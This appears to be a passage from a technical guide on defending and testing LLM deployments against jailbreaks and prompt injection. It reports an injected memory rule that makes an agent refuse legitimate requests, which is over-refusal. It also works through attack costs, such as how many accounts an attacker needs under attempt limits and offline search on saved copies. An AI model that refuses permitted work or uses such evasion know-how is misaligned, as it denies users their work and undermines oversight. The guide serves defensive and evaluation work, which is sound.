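The effect was milder in a second batch of runs, where the agent completed 52% of legitimate requests. Ordinary use afterwards raised the rate to about 60–65%, but the bad rule stayed in memory. The attack also works only if the agent follows the original injection, and three newer models did not.

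Refusals can increase even without an attacker. Noor and Jiang found that SED's judge sometimes labelled harmless actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Le and colleagues saw a similar problem on the harmless half of an agent-misuse benchmark, where a fixed set of 14 rules raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 0% to 5.1%. The agent's score on these tasks fell from 66.9% without rules to 64.7% with the fixed set, and to 63.1% when SED kept learning.

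One remedy is to show the system what it should still allow. *Membrane* (2026) describes a safety memory that stores criteria for unsafe requests and matching criteria for safe ones. Noor and Jiang similarly gave SED a harmless example alongside the attack, which raised the completion rate for legitimate requests from 52% to 82%.

They also tested an automatic check. Before SED saves a rule, a model writes eight harmless requests of the relevant kind, and SED has to narrow the rule if it would block them. This raised the completion rate to 88%, but on a second agent the check did worse than the single harmless example. Neither method fully solved the problem, because the agent sometimes refused legitimate requests that the rule clearly allowed.

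### Old attacks that work again

Training on new attacks can make a model worse at recognising old ones. Storing lessons in the context does not avoid this, because the system has to drop some when space runs out. In the CLaaS experiment, the version with examples in its context forgot more than the one trained by self-distillation.

Sangfor's system guards against forgetting by starting from the same base model each time and training it on the examples kept from every previous round. It then tests the new version on the old threats and the new one, using the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless requests. The new version can be deployed only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any old one.

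Ming and colleagues report that this worked over six rounds. The first round dealt with jailbreaks written in classical Chinese, on which the classifier scored 96.7 after that round and 96.2 five rounds later. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. These results cover requests and single exchanges, not long conversations, and the researchers did not run a new adaptive search against each version.

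Full retraining may not always be necessary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a classifier updated on one attack after another kept its knowledge of earlier attacks. But a system has to detect a threat before it can learn from it. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on false claims about territorial sovereignty, it scored only 18.8 because its detector for unusual prompts treated the claims as ordinary text and never triggered an update.

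### Saved copies and offline search

Online learning hinders attackers only while they have to search on the live system. A saved adapter or list of rules doesn't change, so anyone who obtains a copy can search for attacks against it privately. Rules in a system prompt are especially easy to obtain.

Le and colleagues stopped the SED defence from learning after 100 harmful goals while the X-Teaming attack continued. X-Teaming achieved 13.4% of goals overall against the frozen memory, 9.4% against one that kept learning, and 23.4% without a defence. Most of the protection thus came from what SED learned from the first 100 goals, but continued learning stopped some further attacks. In a separate experiment, Fallah and colleagues found that the unchanged Qwen model's compliance fell from 54.3% when the attacker had one message to 27.2% with three and 16.1% with five.

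Neither experiment gave an attacker a private copy or tested whether prompts found on an old copy still worked after an update. An operator should assume that some still work, since each update changes only part of the system. Old copies are useful for reversing a bad update, but they need the same protection as the live copy. Restoring one also brings back any weaknesses that later updates had fixed.

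### Attempt limits and account bans

The service's records can limit attackers without making any single prompt less likely to work. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success and that an account may make 50 attempts. The chance that one account succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 4.9%.

By the earlier formula, an attacker needs 693 attempts, or about 14 accounts, for a 50% chance of success. The table shows how the number of accounts changes with the limit.

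| Attempts per account | Chance that one account succeeds | Accounts for even odds | Accounts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 70 | 300 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 14 | 60 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 4 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 | 3 |

If each account costs $5 to open, 14 accounts cost $70, five times the cost of the queries at $0.02 each. Limits also multiply the benefit of other defences. If retraining cuts the chance of success per attempt to 0.01%, an attacker with 50 attempts per account needs 139 accounts instead of 14.

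These figures are based on the assumption that attackers learn nothing between attempts. But an attacker who opens a new account keeps all the notes from the old one. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, attackers who could see their earlier attempts did much better. Limiting attempts slows this learning but doesn't stop it.

A limit on all requests would also hinder honest users, since a coding assistant can easily send 50 requests in an afternoon. Counting only the requests that a classifier flags is more practical. If the classifier flags half of an attacker's failed attempts and the service bans an account after five flags, each account gets about ten attempts, and the attacker needs about 70 accounts for a 50% chance of success.

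False positives can get honest people banned too. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 2,000 harmless requests will receive one flag on average. If flags were independent, about 37 in every 10,000 such users would reach five flags. The risk is much higher for a chemistry teacher whose ordinary questions resemble harmful ones. A temporary limit followed by human review would do less harm than an automatic ban.

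Account limits do little against prompt injections, because the requests come from the victims' accounts. The service would have to count flagged texts by website or sender instead.

### Detecting related queries across conversations

An attacker with 14 accounts can stay under the limit on each one, so the service also needs to recognise when their requests belong together. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated search got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI but set off many flags. This is a reason to monitor across conversations as well as checking each one. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after repeated flags.

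Sangfor's system already compares conversations with one another, although its purpose is to find new kinds of harmful content. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten most similar training examples.

The system keeps conversations that are more unusual than 99% of its training examples and groups similar ones together. When a group has 30 members, staff review it.

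A similar method could help against an attacker who spreads 700 versions of one request over 14 accounts. If the system recognised the versions as related, it would have grouped 30 of them before the first account had used its 50 attempts. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would have had a 3% chance of succeeding by then.

Real attackers would be harder to group because they can change the topic, language or format between attempts. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable for this reason, so Sangfor's staff collect new techniques from customers, tests and public sources. Human review may also be too slow. An attacker making one attempt every ten seconds would finish all 700 in less than two hours, about as long as Sangfor's staff need to confirm one threat and prepare examples. The service would therefore have to slow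 down or pause suspected accounts while someone investigates.

The school that runs the homework tutor sees only its own traffic, while the model's provider could compare requests from all its API customers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which allows such comparisons. Neither the school nor the provider can see attempts on a downloaded model or a private simulation. Attempt limits and monitoring are therefore most useful when the model's weights are secret and prompts found elsewhere rarely work on it.

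## How to test whether a hardened instance is harder to attack

An operator who has retrained a classifier, salted a model or limited attempts needs to know how much more an attack now costs. To find out, the operator can attack the hardened instance and the original with equal effort and compare the results. The test has seven steps:

1. Write down what the attacker can see, change and spend.
2. Replay old attacks on the hardened instance.
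3. Run a new adaptive search against the hardened instance.
4. Run the same search against the original.
5. Measure how both versions handle harmless requests.
6. Have people attack both versions.
7. Repeat the test after every change.

### The attacker's access, budget and goals

For the school's homework tutor, the attacker is a pupil who sees only the replies, cannot edit the system prompt, and might send 200 messages in a week. A company that sells a model through an API has to plan for attackers with many accounts, programs that search for adversarial prompts, and full control of the prompt. Both the school and the company should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

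The test should run on a copy of the whole deployment, including its system prompt, classifiers and sampling settings, since any of these can change the result. If account bans are part of the defence, the testers need exempt accounts, but they should record when a ban would have stopped them.

The goals should be requests that the instance clearly ought to refuse. FAR.AI created the test set *ClearHarm* in response to benchmarks with many ambiguously harmful questions, such as requests for medical advice. A model that answers such a question may be following its developer's rules, but the test would count the answer as a successful attack. The school could use 50 exercises whose final answers the tutor must not reveal, and count an attack as successful whenever the reply contains the final answer.

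Testing only a small number of goals makes the comparison unreliable. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare defences fairly. Suppose an attack achieves 30 of 100 goals against the original and 20 of another 100 against the hardened version. The 95% margin of error on that ten-point difference is about 12 points, so the defence may have had no effect.

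### What a replay can show

Replaying old attacks is cheap and quickly reveals a defence that doesn't work at all. Suppose the operator sends 300 old prompts to the hardened instance and none succeeds. If p is the share of such prompts that would succeed, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

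This limit applies only to prompts of the same kind, and only if the 300 are a random sample of them. It does not cover prompts that an attacker would find by searching against the new defence. If the 300 are close variants of ten techniques, and the variants of each technique succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials and the upper limit rises to 26%. The result is even weaker evidence if the operator trained the defence on the same prompts.

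The figures in the next table are invented. They show how two defences can look equally good when old prompts are replayed, even though one costs an attacker ten times as much to break. All 300 old prompts worked on the original instance, and each query costs $0.02.

| Invented example | Original | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompts that still work, out of 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
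| Median queries to a first success in a new search | 50 | 60 | 600 |
| Median cost of a first success | $1.00 | $1.20 | $12.00 |

Defence A might be a filter that has learned the wording of the old prompts, so the attacker only has to reword them to get past it. Defence B might also block most rewordings. An operator who only replayed the old prompts would have no reason to prefer B, and might choose A because it was cheaper to run.

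Some public benchmarks replay known attacks. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, first grades a system on ordinary harmful requests and then applies widely known jailbreaks. It reports the difference between the two results as a "Resilience Gap". The gap is a useful measure of how well a system withstands attacks that anyone can copy, but a developer can close it by training on those attacks.

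### The same search against both versions

The new search should start from scratch on the hardened instance and use the results it gets there to guide later attempts. Nasr and colleagues criticise tests that run a standard attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. At least one attack in the test should therefore be designed specifically to beat the defence, as in the study of twelve defences.

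Running the search on the original instance as well shows whether the search is strong enough to measure a difference. If it fails against both versions, it was probably too weak. If it achieves half the goals after 40 queries on the original and 400 on the hardened instance, hardening has increased the number of queries that attacks of that kind need by about ten times.

The searches against the original and hardened instances should use the same attacking model, number of queries, feedback and tuning time. If an operator allows 1,000 queries per goal against the original instance but only 100 against the hardened one, fewer attacks will succeed against the hardened one even if the defence has no effect. Results also vary from run to run, so the operator should repeat each search several times with different random starts.

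The operator must include failed searches in the results. Suppose 10 of 100 searches succeed, after a median of 50 queries, and the other 90 each use up their budget of 1,000. Reporting "a median of 50 queries to success" would make a strong defence look weak. The operator should instead report the share of goals achieved after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries.

For a salted deployment, the operator should also try the prompts found on one salted copy on several others. If most of the prompts still work, an attacker needs only one search to attack all the copies, even if that search takes a long time.

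### Success-by-budget curves

A curve of success against budget shows more than a single attack success rate. If one model complies at once and another refuses nine times before complying, both have a success rate of 100% after ten attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, a June 2026 paper, plot success against the computing work that the attack requires. For each limit on the number of rounds, they calculate two values:

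risk = share of trials that succeed within the limit,

compute = average number of arithmetic operations used per trial up to the limit.

A trial ends at the first successful attack. Its compute is the total used by the target, any attacking model, and the grader that checks the replies. Running each model takes about 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations. The researchers summarise each curve of risk against compute by the compute at which risk first reaches 50%.

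They tested three attacks on small open-weight models: the 2023 gradient search, which evaluates 128 candidate prompts in each round; PAIR; and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight known ways of disguising a request. Each attack had up to ten rounds for each of 200 harmful goals from HarmBench. The table shows the compute needed for 50% risk, in trillions of operations, with the success rate per goal after ten rounds in brackets.

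| Model | Gradient search | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example replies | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, then on preferences between replies | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, then by reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
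| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The first three rows are versions of one model from successive stages of its training. The earliest was the hardest to attack, and JailBroken needed half as much compute against the last version as against the first. A developer who tested the model after the first stage and then continued training would have overestimated the security of the finished version.

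Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. PAIR and JailBroken required more resources to succeed against it than against the original, but the gradient search was much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language. Against PAIR, the original resisted better at small budgets and the safety-trained version at larger ones, so a test at a single budget could have favoured either model.

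The compute an attack needed also depended on the attacker's goal. For SafeRL, JailBroken needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk on harassment as on cybercrime. An operator worried about one kind of misuse should therefore plot a separate curve for it.

The comparison between model sizes needs more care because larger models take more compute to run. The gradient search needed 20 times as much compute against the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5B version, but the 7B version has about 15 times as many parameters, which explains most of the increase. JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as much, but by the paper's formula, most of its compute against the 0.5B version went to running the grader, which has 8 billion parameters.

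Attackers who rent a model pay by the token and risk losing accounts, so their costs do not follow the amount of compute an attack uses. For these attackers, an operator can draw the same curve with queries or dollars on the horizontal axis. Compute is the better measure for attackers who run their own copy of the model.

Attackers may also search for prompts on a different model from the one they target. In another experiment, suffixes optimised on one open-weight model achieved 15% of goals on Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so further optimisation on the first model would probably have added little.

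The rankings were very similar on a second benchmark of 100 goals. Ten rounds is few, especially for a gradient search that originally ran for 500 steps, so "Not reached" means only that the attack did not reach 50% within ten rounds. None of the attacks was adapted to a particular defence.

### Tests that stop too early

Tests that send each request once and record a refusal as a pass can miss attacks that work on a later try. Ehghaghi and colleagues report a JailBroken trial on the earliest Tulu 3 version in which the model refused nine prompts in a row, then complied with the tenth, which used the same disguise as the second.

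Longer conversations can also change the result. Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. The two models looked almost equally safe against single-message attacks, but GPT-5.4's rate was more than twice as high in the longer ones. All three versions of Amazon's Nova were more vulnerable to single messages, so a test needs both kinds of attack.

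### Errors by automatic graders

A search produces thousands of replies, and testers usually use a classifier or another language model to decide which are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of these graders with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the graders were on average only slightly better than guessing. One grader's accuracy on replies to plain harmful requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another.

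Those figures exaggerate the problem for a typical test, because people labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the many obvious refusals that graders handle easily. But the flagged replies determine the attack success rate, so errors on them matter a great deal.

A grader's false alarms inflate success rates most for attacks that produce many replies. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attack that collects 300 replies per goal will appear to succeed on about 95% of goals even if the model never helps. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which sends many altered copies of a request, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

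The researchers corrected the rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This leaves out harmful replies that the grader missed. If recall is the share of harmful replies that it catches, then for a set of individual replies

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall.

If 40% of replies are flagged, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, the true rate is 25%. People have to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies to estimate precision and recall.

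They should do this separately for the original and the hardened instance, because a defence can change the style of the replies. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that minor changes to harmful replies could increase the share a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points, even though the replies were still harmful. A defence that only made the model sound more cautious could therefore appear to reduce harm.

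Adding more graders may not help, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that they were sometimes almost unanimously wrong. It recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If half of flagged replies are real successes, three independent ones have an 88% chance of including at least one. Grading mistakes on the same goal are often related, so a person should still read the replies that decide an important result.

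### The effect on harmless requests

A defence can lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind. Suppose an instance complies with 20% of attack attempts and refuses 2% of harmless requests. If the operator adds a program that refuses half of all messages at random, the success rate per attempt falls to 10%, but the instance now refuses 51% of harmless requests. An attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 89%.

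The operator should therefore send the same harmless requests to both versions. Most should come from ordinary traffic, but some should resemble the forbidden ones, because those are the most likely to produce false positives. The tutor's test set might include requests for a hint, a worked example with different numbers, or a check of an answer the pupil already has. Testers should also read some of the replies, because an instance can answer every request and still give worse help.

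Detecting rare refusals requires a large sample. If an instance refuses none of 500 harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the same calculation as for the replay.

Many classifiers have an adjustable threshold, like the safety margin that Anthropic widened for Fable 5, so a classifier with a strict threshold may look more robust than a better one with a loose threshold. For a fair comparison, the operator should set both to refuse the same share of harmless requests before running the attacks.

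### Human testers

People notice weaknesses that a search program would not look for. In the study of twelve defences, competition participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

Testers who know which version is hardened may try harder to break it, or give up sooner. Gray Swan hides the names of the models in its public competitions, and an operator can likewise hide which version of an instance is which. Half the testers should start with the original and half with the hardened version, because what they learn from attacking one will help them attack the other. The operator should record how long each person takes to reach a first success, and keep those who never succeed in the data.

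Paying people for each successful attack gives them a reason to keep trying, but it also encourages them to submit many variants of one trick. Grouping these attacks by technique gives a better idea of how many separate weaknesses remain.

### Repeating the test

Small configuration changes can undo a good result. In Cisco's tests, multi-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about 45 percentage points more often with its reasoning mode off than with it on. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money would have an instance that is much easier to attack, even though its weights are the same.

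A full test after every edit to the system prompt would be expensive, but the replay, the harmless requests and a short search can run automatically each time. The longer search and human testing can be reserved for larger changes, such as a new model, a retrained classifier or a new tool that lets an agent send email. Adding the successful prompts from each round to the replay set for the next makes old weaknesses less likely to return unnoticed.

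### What public measures report

Published tests can help an operator choose a model before this work begins. Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse give, for each of 54 models, the chance that one attempt gets past the model's safeguards. They use both single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan collects attacks through its competitions and keeps its benchmark items private, so developers cannot train on them.

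Comparisons with other tests depend on what counts as an attempt. In Gray Swan's competition statistics, each user message is one attempt, while in some other tests a whole conversation is one attempt.

The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. One of the index's five component tests applies common adversarial techniques.

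Two models can get similar index scores even if one refuses too much and the other too little, so an operator should look at the rates of over-refusal and under-refusal separately. The index tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safeguard classifiers. Adding a classifier to an open-weight model could therefore produce a better result than its index score suggests, but also more false positives.

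FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the price of a successful search, which neither measure does. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal, which Ferreira reported on in November 2026, is instead meant to rate how serious a particular jailbreak is.

| Measure | What it reports | What the operator still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks | Chance of a success within one attempt | The cost of a search on the operator's instance, and harmless refusals |
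| Artificial Analysis' Safety Index | Refusals of harmful requests combined with answers to harmless ones | Attacks tuned to the operator's defence |
| Frontier Model Forum's scale | Severity of one jailbreak | How hard the next jailbreak is to find |

The Forum's three criteria (capability gains, scope and ease of deployment) resemble parts of an earlier draft by Anthropic. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on the draft on July 3. It covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the sum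 understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

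An operator can grade the successful attacks from a test in a similar way. If hardening reduces successful attacks from 20 to five, but those five include every attack that produced useful help with a serious crime, the instance is hardly safer.
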